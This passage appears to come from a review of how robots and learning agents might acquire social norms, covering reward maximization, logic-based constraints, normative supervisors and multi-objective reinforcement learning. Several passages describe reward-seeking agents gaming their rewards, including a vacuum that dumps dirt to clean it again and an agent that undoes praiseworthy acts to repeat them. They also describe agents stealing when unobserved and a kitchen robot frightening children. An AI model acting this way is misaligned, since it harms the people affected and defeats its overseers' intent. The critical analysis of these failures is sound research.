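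All four experiments measured changes in errors and time spent. The first two also used questionnaires to measure changes in attitudes to careful work (with direct and indirect questions), in the perceived strength of the norm, and in intentions. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. They counted a value above 3 as evidence that the type of message mattered, and a value below 1/3 as evidence that it didn't.

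| Experiment | Participants | Evidence for an effect | Evidence against | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | none | norm strength, intentions | errors, time, both attitude measures |
| 2 | 48 | direct attitude (3.1) | errors, indirect attitude, norm strength | time, intentions |
| 3 | 108 | none | errors, time | none |
| 4 | 105 | errors (15.1) | time | none |

Both positive results favored the role-based message over the rule-based one and the control. In Experiment 4, participants filled in the questionnaire between the message and the second passage, and Wen and colleagues think this made them reflect on their role. But the questionnaire repeatedly included the phrase "a job I am paid to do", which echoes the role-based message. In Experiment 1, participants also filled in a questionnaire at that point, after an earlier one at the start, and there was no clear effect on errors.

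Two of the sixteen tests gave positive results, which may well be due to chance, and the researchers warn of false positives. The experiments also studied how to remind people of their own role, not whether a robot that reasons from its role behaves better.

Rank is a simpler aspect of a role. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played an air-traffic game with artificial teammates that recommended routes. Each participant held a two-star rank, and the teammates had one, two or three stars. The teammates looked either human or like a machine, but all gave equally reliable advice.

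Participants were more likely to accept advice from a one-star teammate than from a three-star one, with odds 1.56 times as high. Gall and Stanton had expected people to trust high-ranking human-like teammates more. Participants also blamed three-star human-like teammates 0.62 points more than one-star ones on a seven-point scale, but rank made no significant difference to blame for machine-like teammates.

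These results may not mean that people expect more of a superior, because it isn't clear that participants thought of the teammates as superiors. When asked whether each teammate was a leader or a follower, they gave almost identical ratings to all the ranks. Gall and Stanton therefore urge caution about every finding on rank. The human-like teammates also differed in hair and eye color, which could have affected the results.

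### Standards that fit a social role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position without relying on Confucian ethics. It argues that an AI system should meet the normative standards appropriate to its social role. This challenges the common assumption that the system should satisfy human preferences, expressed as a reward function.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system is trained to score well on that model. The raters usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is. They are judging whether it is a good answer of its kind, which may not match what they want for themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from this that the training already aligns systems with the standards of a role, although developers describe it as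 alignment with preferences.

A reward model learned in one role is therefore also a poor guide to another. A single numerical reward can work for buying groceries, where people readily trade cost against quality. But over a whole life, people's values change, and some are hard to compare on one scale. A designer could use different rewards for different contexts, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for limited systems. For a general assistant, they think this approach only combines solutions to narrow problems.

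They propose the ideal of a good assistant as the standard. A good assistant admits that it may not know what the person wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It considers the person's lasting values as well as their immediate request, and it may refuse to harm others. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that preference data don't update as users and the world change.

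This is a stronger argument against preferences as the goal of training than against reward as a method. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that developers already use reward models to teach systems the standards of a role.

### Unjust roles

People disagree about what roles require, and some roles are unjust. A robot that learned the role of aide in a hospital where aides never question doctors might not speak up about a wrong dose. Wen and colleagues warn that companies could use persuasive robots to encourage overwork, and that governments could use them to encourage people to follow inequitable norms.

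The duty to remonstrate offers some protection because it makes objecting part of the role. But Zhu and colleagues concede that a son's rebuke of his father may be neither effective nor encouraged, because the father has more power. They add that robots will rarely play the son. Many robots will still be subordinates, though, so this protection may be weakest where people most need it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. They propose that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, which should be justifiable to each of them on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. For a robot aide, that would include patients and nurses as well as the hospital and the manufacturer. If people can't actually agree, designers could use the norms they would hypothetically agree to. Where a system has little effect on others, people could each use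 their own version. For more dangerous systems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties would at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes.

Hypothetical agreement still requires somebody to judge what people would accept, and that judge may well be the company that built the robot. Earp and colleagues stress that the provider, as a third party, shapes every relationship between a person and an AI system. Making this reply also means giving up part of the original view. If an aide's duties count only when patients and nurses could reasonably accept them, then fair agreement determines what the robot owes people, and its role is secondary.

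## The case that reward is enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a reward model can teach a system the standards of a role. Some leading researchers in reinforcement learning go much further and expect a machine that is good enough at maximizing reward to learn whatever social skills it needs in its environment, without separate mechanisms for norms or roles.

### Two hypotheses about reward

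Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time. If this is right, a designer who wants a robot to be polite can in principle express that goal as a reward function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows that the hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions.

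In *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later suggested that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximize reward. This hypothesis is about what an agent would learn while pursuing almost any reward in a world as complicated as ours, whereas the earlier reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express.

"Reward is enough" gives the example of an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To gather as many as possible, the agent might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, and eventually build a company. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program whose only reward in Go was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, but AlphaZero learned them together.

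Silver and colleagues grant that a designer can produce any behavior by rewarding exactly that behavior. They intend a much stronger claim, that the abilities arise from rewards for other things. A robot that learned to knock on doors while being rewarded for delivering laundry would be evidence for this claim, but a robot rewarded for knocking would not.

### Social skill as a by-product

Researchers often use game theory to define social intelligence as finding an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Silver and colleagues instead treat other people as part of one agent's environment. What people do affects the agent's reward, so an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually collect more. Silver and colleagues conclude that if an environment calls for social intelligence, maximizing reward will produce it. A reward-maximizing agent may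 even do better than it would in equilibrium, because it can exploit other people's mistakes.

"Reward is enough" describes a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps as judged by occasional human inspection. To maximize that reward, the robot would have to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict future mess from what people say, and encourage young children to make less of it. One could extend the example to manners. If parents switch off the robot when it is rude, the kitchen gets dirtier, so the robot has a reason to be polite.

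This is a better argument for social skill than for following norms. The social skills that Silver and colleagues mention include bluffing and hiding information, and their squirrel deceives its rivals about where it keeps its nuts. A kitchen robot could keep children tidy by encouraging them or by frightening them, and a reward for cleanliness favors whichever works better. Frightening them would reduce the robot's reward only if an adult noticed and intervened, as with theft in ShopWorld.

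A designer could respond by changing the reward. Silver and colleagues allow for rewards that come from people, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a remark in ordinary language. Such rewards would probably make the robot kinder to children, but the norm would then come from the people giving feedback rather than as a by-product of cleaning.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton, two of the four who wrote *Reward is Enough*, later argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world, because training on human data limits them to what people already know. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward comes from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty, rather than from an expert who rates the recipe in advance. Similarly,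 a robot that interrupts a nurse can observe the nurse's annoyance as a consequence, whereas a rater who reads a description of the scene has to guess.

Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal, instead of having the agent pursue one fixed signal. For someone who wants to get fitter, the signals might be heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction would then guide adjustments to the network, so the system would have two levels, with human feedback at the top and measurements of the world below. They expect such an agent to notice when it causes concern or distress and to change what it does. They also concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in.

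How a robot learns to behave in public depends largely on whose feedback affects its reward. An owner may be delighted with a robot that pushes to the front of a queue, but the people behind it would object, so their reactions would have to affect the reward too.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*. Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia, one of the company's investors, describe its planned "superlearner" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The system would have no pre-training and discover everything through its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government investor, likewise describes agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. Sutton has predicted that people will one day see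 large language models as a "momentary fixation of the world", according to *Experience beats knowledge* in NUS News.

The superlearner starts without human data, so it would have to learn social norms from how people react to it. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text about norms such as waiting in line and keeping quiet in libraries.

### Norms as terms in a utility function

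Silver and Sutton say little about norms in particular, but economists and philosophers have a simple way to turn a norm into a number. They describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and add a term for the norm. Bicchieri does this in her theory of conditional norms. For two people, her formula comes to:

utility = own payoff − k × the loss that a breach of the norm causes the other person

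Here k is zero or more and measures how much a person cares about the norm. With more than two people, the loss is the largest that any breach causes to anyone other than the person who committed it.

Suppose two housemates each decide whether to clean a shared kitchen. If both clean, each gets a payoff of 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cleans, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Without a norm, each housemate gets a higher payoff by not cleaning, whatever the other does.

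Now add a norm that each should clean if the other does. Anyone who skips while the other cleans reduces the other's payoff from 2 to 0, which is a loss of 2. The utilities for someone whose housemate cleans are:

- cleaning: 2
- skipping: 3 − 2k

If the housemate cleans, cleaning is better whenever k is above 0.5. If the housemate doesn't clean, skipping doesn't violate the norm, and it gives a utility of 1 while cleaning gives 0 at most. Ordinary maximization of this function therefore produces Bicchieri's conditional compliance, in which a person cleans only as long as the housemate does.

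The deduction applies whether or not anyone finds out, so the formula avoids the problem with ShopWorld's original reward. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes people who keep a norm for outside reasons, such as fear of punishment, from people who find keeping it rewarding in itself, and suggests telling them apart by how much their compliance depends on outside rewards. In Bicchieri's formula, a fine would lower the payoff, while k represents the motive that remains without one.

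People's attachment to a norm can also change. The simulated players in *Punish and Voice* choose whether to contribute to a shared fund, and their chance of contributing depends on an individual drive and a norm drive. Their tendency to follow the norm changes as they see how others behave. A robot could update its own k in the same way.

The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to supply the norm. Bicchieri's full formula includes a function that specifies what the norm requires of each person, and without it there would be no breach to measure. Supporters of explicit norms could fairly say that she has put a norm inside the utility function, where it still functions as a norm.

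### Norms as stored action values

In a second approach, the agent learns how good or bad each action is, so it needs no list of norms. The psychologist Cushman (2013) uses this approach to explain why so much of human morality feels like a set of rules about actions.

His account relies on two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-based learner keeps a model of causes and effects, predicts where each action would lead, and chooses the best result. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action in each situation. If it expects 1.3 from an action and receives 2.0, it raises the stored value part of the way, perhaps to 1.5. An action also gains value by leading to a situation where a valuable action is available, so values spread back from a reward to the steps before it. The learner comes to act well without a model of why its actions work. Rats that have learned to press a lever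 for food sometimes keep pressing it even after they have eaten so much that they no longer want any.

Most people would flip a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but few would push someone into its path to save the five. According to Cushman, model-based thinking favors saving the five in both cases. But pushing people has a low stored value because it has usually led to tears and punishment, while flipping switches has no such history.

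Cushman also cites an experiment in which volunteers performed pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun at a person or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew nobody would be hurt. The reaction was weaker when they watched someone else do the same things. This suggests they disliked the action itself as well as its usual results.

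These stored values depend on context. For example, swinging a hammer is fine when the target is a nail but not when it is a shin. In that respect, the values resemble the context-specific norms that Malle and colleagues describe. Cushman calls stored values an efficient compression of past experience. A robot that had them could avoid pushing people without looking up a rule.

Arnold and colleagues objected that a machine should not need trial and error to learn not to stab people. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) offers a partial answer. The model-based system can train the stored values by simulating actions that nobody has performed, and children also learn from warnings. She adds a third system, a reflex that holds people back when they expect something unpleasant. The combined outputs of the three systems determine what a person does.

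Others would extend this approach beyond simple habits. The philosopher Peter Railton argues that people can learn abstract models of causes and values from experience. Julia Haas has proposed training artificial agents in small simulated worlds where they must weigh profit against fair dealing.

Ayars (2016) doubts that model-free learning can explain moral judgment. People learn to dislike many actions without thinking them wrong. A child who has burned a hand on a stove avoids touching it, but doesn't condemn others who touch it. Ayars also finds little evidence for one of the theory's main predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge the same case differently.

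The first objection is especially serious for a robot that is supposed to notice when people break norms, because assigning a low value to pushing affects only the robot's own actions.

Cushman acknowledges limits to his own account. The aversion to incest seems to be partly innate, and communities pass on many rules, such as bans on eating pork, by stating them. He suggests that a stated rule may turn into a habit, or that stored values may determine when a person recalls a rule. The second suggestion still requires explicit norms, with reward guiding their recall.

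### Norms among agents that punish each other

Stored values explain how one person might learn a norm from others who already enforce it, but not how a group comes to enforce any norm. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this with simulated agents that each maximized their own reward.

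Each population had 12 agents, eight of which played at a time. They moved around a small two-dimensional world, eating berries of different colors. One color was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it began to reduce the value of every berry the agent ate. The agents saw only colored pixels and began with no concept of a norm or a punishment. They could fire a beam at one another.

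The researchers compared three conditions. In the first there were no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed color in the eyes of the others, though it couldn't see the mark itself. In the third, a harmless berry was taboo as well, which the researchers call a "silly rule". The rewards were:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Eating a berry | +4 |
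| Eating a berry after the poison takes effect | +1 |
| Hitting an unmarked agent with the beam | −20 |
| Hitting a marked agent with the beam | +15 |
| Being hit | −35 |

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal for them to connect the two. With a taboo, they first learned to punish marked agents and then to avoid the berries that led to punishment. Groups with a taboo earned more total reward than groups without one, even though each justified punishment reduced the group's total by a net 20 points.

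The silly rule also helped for a while. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods. In the fourth, fifth and sixth, groups with both taboos earned more reward than groups with one, though the difference in the sixth was not statistically significant after correction for ten comparisons. Punishing works the same way whatever the rule, so an extra rule gives agents more practice at it. With better enforcement, the agents then learned to avoid the poison sooner. When the researchers put single agents in an empty room with one berry or one marked agent, those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish and more reluctant to eat the poison.

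This is good evidence that reward maximizers can learn to enforce and obey rules they cannot state. It is weaker evidence that norms emerge from reward, because the researchers chose the taboos, marked the offenders and rewarded the agents for punishing them. They say they did not model how the rules arise.

The agents' obedience also depends on enforcement. Eating the harmless taboo berry earns 4 points and risks losing 35, so it raises the expected score whenever the chance of punishment is below 4/35, or about 11%. If the others stopped punishing, an agent that kept learning would have no reason to avoid that berry. By the standard of Malle and colleagues, these agents don't comply with a norm, since they have no representation of what others do and demand.

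In human groups, nobody receives 15 points for punishing, so punishment needs another explanation. Köster and colleagues suggest that people may punish those who fail to punish, or that the habit began with people who were rewarded for helping victims retaliate. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* proposes more simply that people find familiar behavior pleasant to watch and unexpected behavior unpleasant, so they are friendlier to those who act as usual. This could start enforcement without any concept of a norm, but it would also make people unfriendly to a neighbor who goes without a coat in winter, which Bicchieri counts as surprising but not a breach of a norm.

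### The practical appeal for robots

Engineers have reasons to like rewards even if they doubt that norms reduce to them. In socially aware navigation, where a robot moves among pedestrians, a designer can add penalties for coming too close or passing on the wrong side. The robot then weighs these penalties against lost time, as in the library example.

Rewards also handle uncertainty well. In that example, the detour took 4 extra steps, for a total penalty of 4. Suppose the penalty for disturbing the study group is 5, but the robot isn't sure whether the people at the table are studying or waiting for a bus. If q is the chance that they are studying, the expected penalty for going straight through is 5q, which is more than 4 only when q is above 0.8. With a penalty of 20, the robot would take the detour whenever q was above 0.2. A stronger norm therefore protects people even when the robot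 is fairly sure the norm doesn't apply. A rule such as "if people are studying, go around" needs a further instruction for cases where the robot can't tell.

Designers can also learn the numbers from data. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* describes a "normative prior", a model trained on examples of normal and abnormal behavior, which steers an agent's reinforcement learning toward normal behavior. The examples can come from children's stories, but stories written 10 or 20 years ago may reflect outdated parenting norms, and a robot trained on them could perpetuate those norms. A handwritten list of norms also goes out of date, though it is easier to correct.

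*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't leave two goals unranked, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' worry about values that are hard to compare applies here too. A hospital robot would need an exchange rate between a patient's dignity and a nurse's time, even if the hospital staff thought there wasn't one.

### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers have long had a general method, called consequentializing, for turning duties into something to maximize. Someone who only wanted as few broken promises as possible would break one to stop two strangers from breaking theirs, but most people who believe in a duty to keep promises would refuse. To match their view, a ranking of outcomes has to depend on who is acting. For each person, any outcome in which they break a promise ranks below one in which two strangers break theirs. With enough adjustments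 of this kind, a ranking can reproduce nearly any duty.

A reward function can easily encode a duty, because it can refer directly to the robot's own actions. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward function for any policy that names one action for each state. The robot receives +1 when it takes that action and −1 when it takes any other. It can earn +1 at every step only by following the policy, so a robot that maximizes this reward will do its duty in every state the policy covers.

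Critics reply that the redescription explains nothing. On this account, breaking the promise is wrong because the outcome ranks lower, and the outcome ranks lower because it contains a broken promise. The recipe has the same defect, since the designer must know what the robot should do in each state before specifying any rewards. Neither the policy nor the reward provides guidance in situations the designer never considered.

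A defender can accept this and still find the translation useful, because it lets one planner handle duties and ordinary tasks together. Silver and colleagues don't rely on the translation, since they set aside rewards chosen to induce a particular behavior. Cushman's account isn't circular either, because tears and punishment are bad for a child whether or not there is a rule against pushing. But a reward that is independent of the duty may not produce the behavior the duty requires. A child who gets toys by pushing others, with no adult around to object, will learn to keep pushing.

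## Combining norms with reward maximization

A designer who doesn't trust a reward to produce good manners as a by-product can still use a reward-maximizing planner by giving the robot norms that limit, correct or supply the reward. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) places such designs on a continuum between rules that people write in advance and behavior that a machine learns entirely from experience. Written rules are easy to inspect, but they can contradict one another and omit preferences that nobody has put into words. A learner adapts to new situations, but its behavior isn't guaranteed and it may exploit flaws in its reward.

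Researchers have put the norm in several different places:

| Design | Where the norm sits |
|---|---|
| Constraint | In a logical formula that the planner satisfies as well as it can before considering reward |
| Supervisor | In a set of rules that a separate program applies before each action |
| Ethical reward | In a second reward function with a large weight |
| Institution | In a program that checks the robot's behavior and issues the reward |
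| Switching | In a policy learned from examples of good behavior |
| Taught norms | In a table of contexts and actions that people correct |

### Norms as constraints

The grid agent of Arnold and colleagues maximizes reward only among the behaviors that best satisfy its norm. To build an agent like this, a designer needs a precise language for norms and a measure of how badly a behavior violates one. Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, describe both. They write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It starts with propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is making noise". It combines them using "not", "and", "or", "if" and four operators:

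- X p: p is true at the next step
- G p: p is true now and at every later step
- F p: p is true now or at some later step
- p U q: q eventually becomes true, and p is true until then

"Never make noise" becomes G ¬noise. A norm that lets a robot disturb a reader once but not twice becomes G(disturb → X G ¬disturb), which means that after disturbing the reader, the robot must never do so again.

A program turns the formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks whether the robot is keeping the norm. The automaton for this norm has three states: no disturbance yet, one disturbance, and norm violated. The planner pairs each state of the world with each state of the automaton to form a model called the product MDP. If the world has 50 states, one for each square the robot can occupy, the product MDP has 150. Standing by the desk after one disturbance is a different state from standing there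 after none, so the planner can choose the best action based only on the current state.

This memory multiplies the number of possible states as norms accumulate. Ten norms with three automaton states each could require 59,049 combinations. Tracking the robot's position in a library of 50 squares as well would bring the total to nearly three million states.

To measure how badly a behavior violates a norm, Kasenberg and colleagues imagine deleting steps from the record until the remaining steps satisfy it. The violation cost is the smallest discounted number of deletions that achieves this:

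violation cost = the smallest possible sum of γᵗ over the deleted steps t

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot disturbs the same reader at steps 2, 5 and 9, counting from step 0. Two of the three disturbances must be deleted, and deleting the later two gives the smallest penalty, 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁹, or about 0.98. Longer violations have larger penalties because they require more deletions. Discounting reduces the penalty for making noise at step 20 to only about 0.12, so a planner that has to make noise at some point has a reason to delay it.

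The planner first finds the policies with the lowest expected violation cost, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

This strict priority works badly when violations can happen by chance. Suppose every trip across the library carries a one-in-a-thousand risk that a wheel will squeak. A robot whose only norm was silence would never leave its charger, because staying there has a lower expected violation cost than any trip. The designer would have to make the task a norm too, or accept a slightly higher violation cost.

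### Norms that conflict

Treating tasks as norms makes conflicts more common, so the planner needs a way to resolve them. Malle and colleagues recommend a method by Kasenberg and Scheutz that gives stronger norms larger weights and has the robot minimize the weighted sum of its violation costs.

Suppose that, for the home-care robot that can't reach its supervisor, the norm of getting permission has a weight of 3 and the norm of relieving pain has a weight of 1. Giving the drug now violates the permission norm for one step, for a penalty of 3. Withholding it violates the pain-relief norm for as long as the pain lasts. With γ at 0.9, the penalty is 1 for one step of pain, 1.9 for two, 2.71 for three and 3.44 for four. The robot should therefore wait if it expects to reach its supervisor within three steps, and otherwise give the drug immediately.

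A long violation of a weak norm can thus outweigh a brief violation of a strong one. That seems reasonable for pain, but it would be alarming if enough minor annoyance could outweigh an injury. Discounting limits this effect. At a γ of 0.9, even an endless violation of a norm with weight 1 adds up to a total penalty of at most 10, so a designer could give the norm against injury a weight above 10 to keep any single norm of that kind from outweighing it. Several minor norms together could still do so.

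Robots that treat every rule as absolute can get stuck when rules conflict. Tennant and colleagues describe an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands still because any move risks violating one of its laws, and this puts its human coworkers in great danger. They also cite experiments in which real "ethical" robots became deadlocked. Weighted penalties for breaking rules avoid this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and people may disagree about which rules should come first.

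Norms written as formulas are easy to change. The designer adds or deletes a formula, and the planner builds a new product MDP. Discovering a new norm for itself is harder for the robot. For this, Kasenberg and colleagues use norm inference, which searches for short formulas that people violate much less than an agent acting at random would.

The comparison with random behavior helps the robot find prohibitions, but it doesn't distinguish them from things people just don't happen to do. In a library, "never shout" and "never wear a top hat" could both score well. Kasenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that the search is slow and relies on propositions, such as "shouting", that someone must define or the robot must learn to recognize.

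### A supervisor that filters actions

Neufeld and colleagues put a separate program, called a normative supervisor, between a reinforcement learner and its actions. At each step, the supervisor uses deontic logic to determine which available actions comply with the norms in the current situation. The learner then chooses the compliant action with the highest expected reward. DIARC's Action Manager also blocks impermissible actions, but it checks them against a list instead of deriving what is permissible from the norms.

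This approach lets designers add norms without retraining the robot. If a hospital introduces quiet hours, for example, the designer can add a rule and the robot will follow it at the next step.

The disadvantage is that the learner's plans don't account for the filter. If it learned its expected rewards without the norms, it may head for a route that the supervisor will block. In the library example, the straight route took 6 steps and the detour around the study group took 10. A robot that was stopped two steps along the straight route and had to return to the start before taking the detour would need 14 steps in all. The robot might also enter a corridor where every available action violates a norm. The filter would then block every action, so the supervisor would need a way to choose the least serious violation.

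Neufeld's later *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) addresses this by making compliance a second reward. The agent learns two values for each action, one for the task and one for compliance, and maximizes

task value + w × compliance value

where w is a positive weight. Since values spread back from later steps to earlier ones, entering the corridor gets a low compliance value and the agent learns to stay out. But this gives up the supervisor's main advantage. When the norms change, the agent's learned compliance values are out of date, and it has to learn new ones.

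### A weight large enough for ethics to win

Neufeld's version relies on a theorem that Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2021. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues prove a similar result in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022). They show that a large enough weight on an ethical reward makes ethical behavior optimal, and illustrate this with a game about litter.

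An agent on its way to work finds garbage blocking its path. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but may hit another walker, or take it to a bin, which is slower. Its individual reward is 20 when it reaches its destination and −1 at every other step. The ethical reward represents the value of civility. The agent loses 1 for violating the norm against hitting the walker and gains 1 for the praiseworthy act of using the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues include praise because some acts are good without being obligatory.

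The agent maximizes its individual reward plus w times its ethical reward. Depending on w, one of three policies is best:

| Policy | Individual value | Ethical value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage aside, whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.50 | below about 5.2 |
| Make sure not to hit the walker | 1.43 | 0.12 | between about 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

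The designer finds the smallest sufficient weight, w, by comparing the two most ethical policies. Using the bin is better when 0.59 + 0.24w is greater than 1.43 + 0.12w, which means w is above 7. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, and a standard learning algorithm converged on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The theorem requires a finite MDP, norms that do not contradict one another, and at least one policy that violates no norms while earning as much praise as possible. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that assign one action to each state. This limits how much an agent can gain by acting unethically, so a large enough weight outweighs that gain.

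This generalizes the fix for ShopWorld, where a high enough penalty deterred every theft. However, the guarantee applies only to optimal policies. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adds the condition that the agent must have learned a policy close enough to the optimal one, so it may still throw garbage at people during training.

The weight also stops working if the individual rewards change. Suppose the agent's errand becomes more urgent and the designer doubles all its individual rewards. The threshold doubles to 14, while the norm and its weight of 7.1 stay the same. Throwing the garbage aside regardless then scores 5.79, avoiding the walker scores 3.71 and using the bin scores 2.88, so the agent would go back to its least ethical policy.

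Rewarding praiseworthy acts could also lead the agent to undo and repeat them. If it could take the garbage out of the bin and put it back, it could earn praise each time, like the vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to clean it up again. Malle and colleagues avoid this by penalizing violations without rewarding compliance.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside, following Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good arguments on every side, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. But many conflicts are less evenly balanced. The home-care robot can't satisfy both of its norms, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, even if one violation is clearly worse than the other. The ethical reward also subtracts 1 for any norm violation, whether serious or minor.

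### Several values in strict order

A robot usually has to respect more than one value. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, rank the values in strict order, so that the agent maximizes the top value first and uses lower values only to break ties. They prove that in any finite MDP, some set of positive weights combines the values into a single reward that reproduces this order, so an ordinary single-reward learner can follow it.

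In their example, an agent chooses once among four actions. The weights are 100 for the top value, 10 for the second and 1 for the third:

| Action | Top value | Second value | Third value | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 |

A and B tie on the top value, and A does better on the second. Weights of 4, 3 and 1 would also put A first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weights that work because they assume that incentives have some downside for the designer.

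*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026) presents an algorithm that handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in less than five hours, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of values. The paper also describes a simulated car trained to respect safety, comfort and "achievement", which stands for the agent's own goal. It reports that the car's behavior depends on how the designer orders these values, so a community that changed its priorities would need new weights and a newly trained agent.

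When values are ranked in a strict order, the higher-ranked value wins every conflict. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, consider this a weakness. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. A doctor probably shouldn't break a promise to one patient to make another slightly more comfortable, but an agent that always ranked welfare above promises would break it.

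Knoks and Slavkovik still prefer this design to a single moral reward, because separate reward functions can represent different moral reasons for and against an action. They also question whether achievement belongs among the moral values. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require only that at least one other value rank above it. If achievement ranks above comfort, the car will sometimes make its passengers uncomfortable to reach its own goal, whereas if achievement ranks last, the car will pursue that goal only as far as the moral values allow.

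A designer who wanted a softer compromise might try smaller weights, but some compromises are out of reach. Suppose a library robot has three options for each day:

- fetch 10 books and disturb readers 10 times
- fetch 4 books and disturb them 5 times
- do nothing

If each book adds 1 to the reward and each disturbance subtracts w, the first option is best when w is below 1, and doing nothing is best when w is above 1. No weight makes the middle option best. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) states that, in general, varying the weights finds only policies on the convex hull, the outer boundary of the achievable averages.

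Alternating between busy days and idle ones would average 5 books and 5 disturbances a day, which is a better average than the middle option gives. The library might still prefer the middle option because no day would be chaotic. The 2026 paper also warns that average reward and average violations can't show whether a designer trained an agent to do well in each episode or only on average.

### Institutions that issue the reward

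Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tie a penalty to each prohibited action in a particular environment. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, describe norms more generally, so that a designer can reuse them elsewhere. They define an institution as a set of roles, actions, artifacts (the objects involved) and norms that link them. Football, for example, is the same institution whether children play it in a meadow with trees as goalposts or robots play it on a proper field at a tournament. To apply an institution to a setting, the designer specifies who fills each role, which behaviors count as each action and which objects count as each artifact, a step Tomic and colleagues call grounding.

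In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)* (2019), the same researchers use an institution to train a simulated robot, Robby, to buy batteries without stealing them. The store's norms say that the buyer must get the goods, must pay at the place of payment, and must get the goods before paying. Training works as follows:

1. The designer grounds the institution, so that Robby is the buyer and a battery is the goods.
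2. As Robby acts, a program keeps the history it needs and labels each norm as fulfilled, violated or neutral.
3. When Robby has fulfilled all the norms, it receives a reward of 1. It also pays a tiny penalty for every step it takes.

Unlike ShopWorld's original agent, Robby gains nothing from a theft that nobody notices.

Robby learned to shop correctly in a store with three items. With 13 items, it failed in nearly all ten trials, because it rarely came across the full sequence of correct actions. Tomic and colleagues then simplified Robby's view of the store by describing only the grounded objects in detail. This reduced its input from 162 numbers to 39, and nearly all the trials succeeded.

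The simpler view also made the policy easier to reuse. When the designers grounded a drill as the goods, Robby bought the drill without retraining. They then gave the policy to a slower simulated robot in a factory yard, where "getting goods" meant lifting a box from a conveyor belt and "paying" meant leaving it at a hatch. The robot completed this task in most episodes. A robot trained in the yard from scratch learned almost nothing in four million steps.

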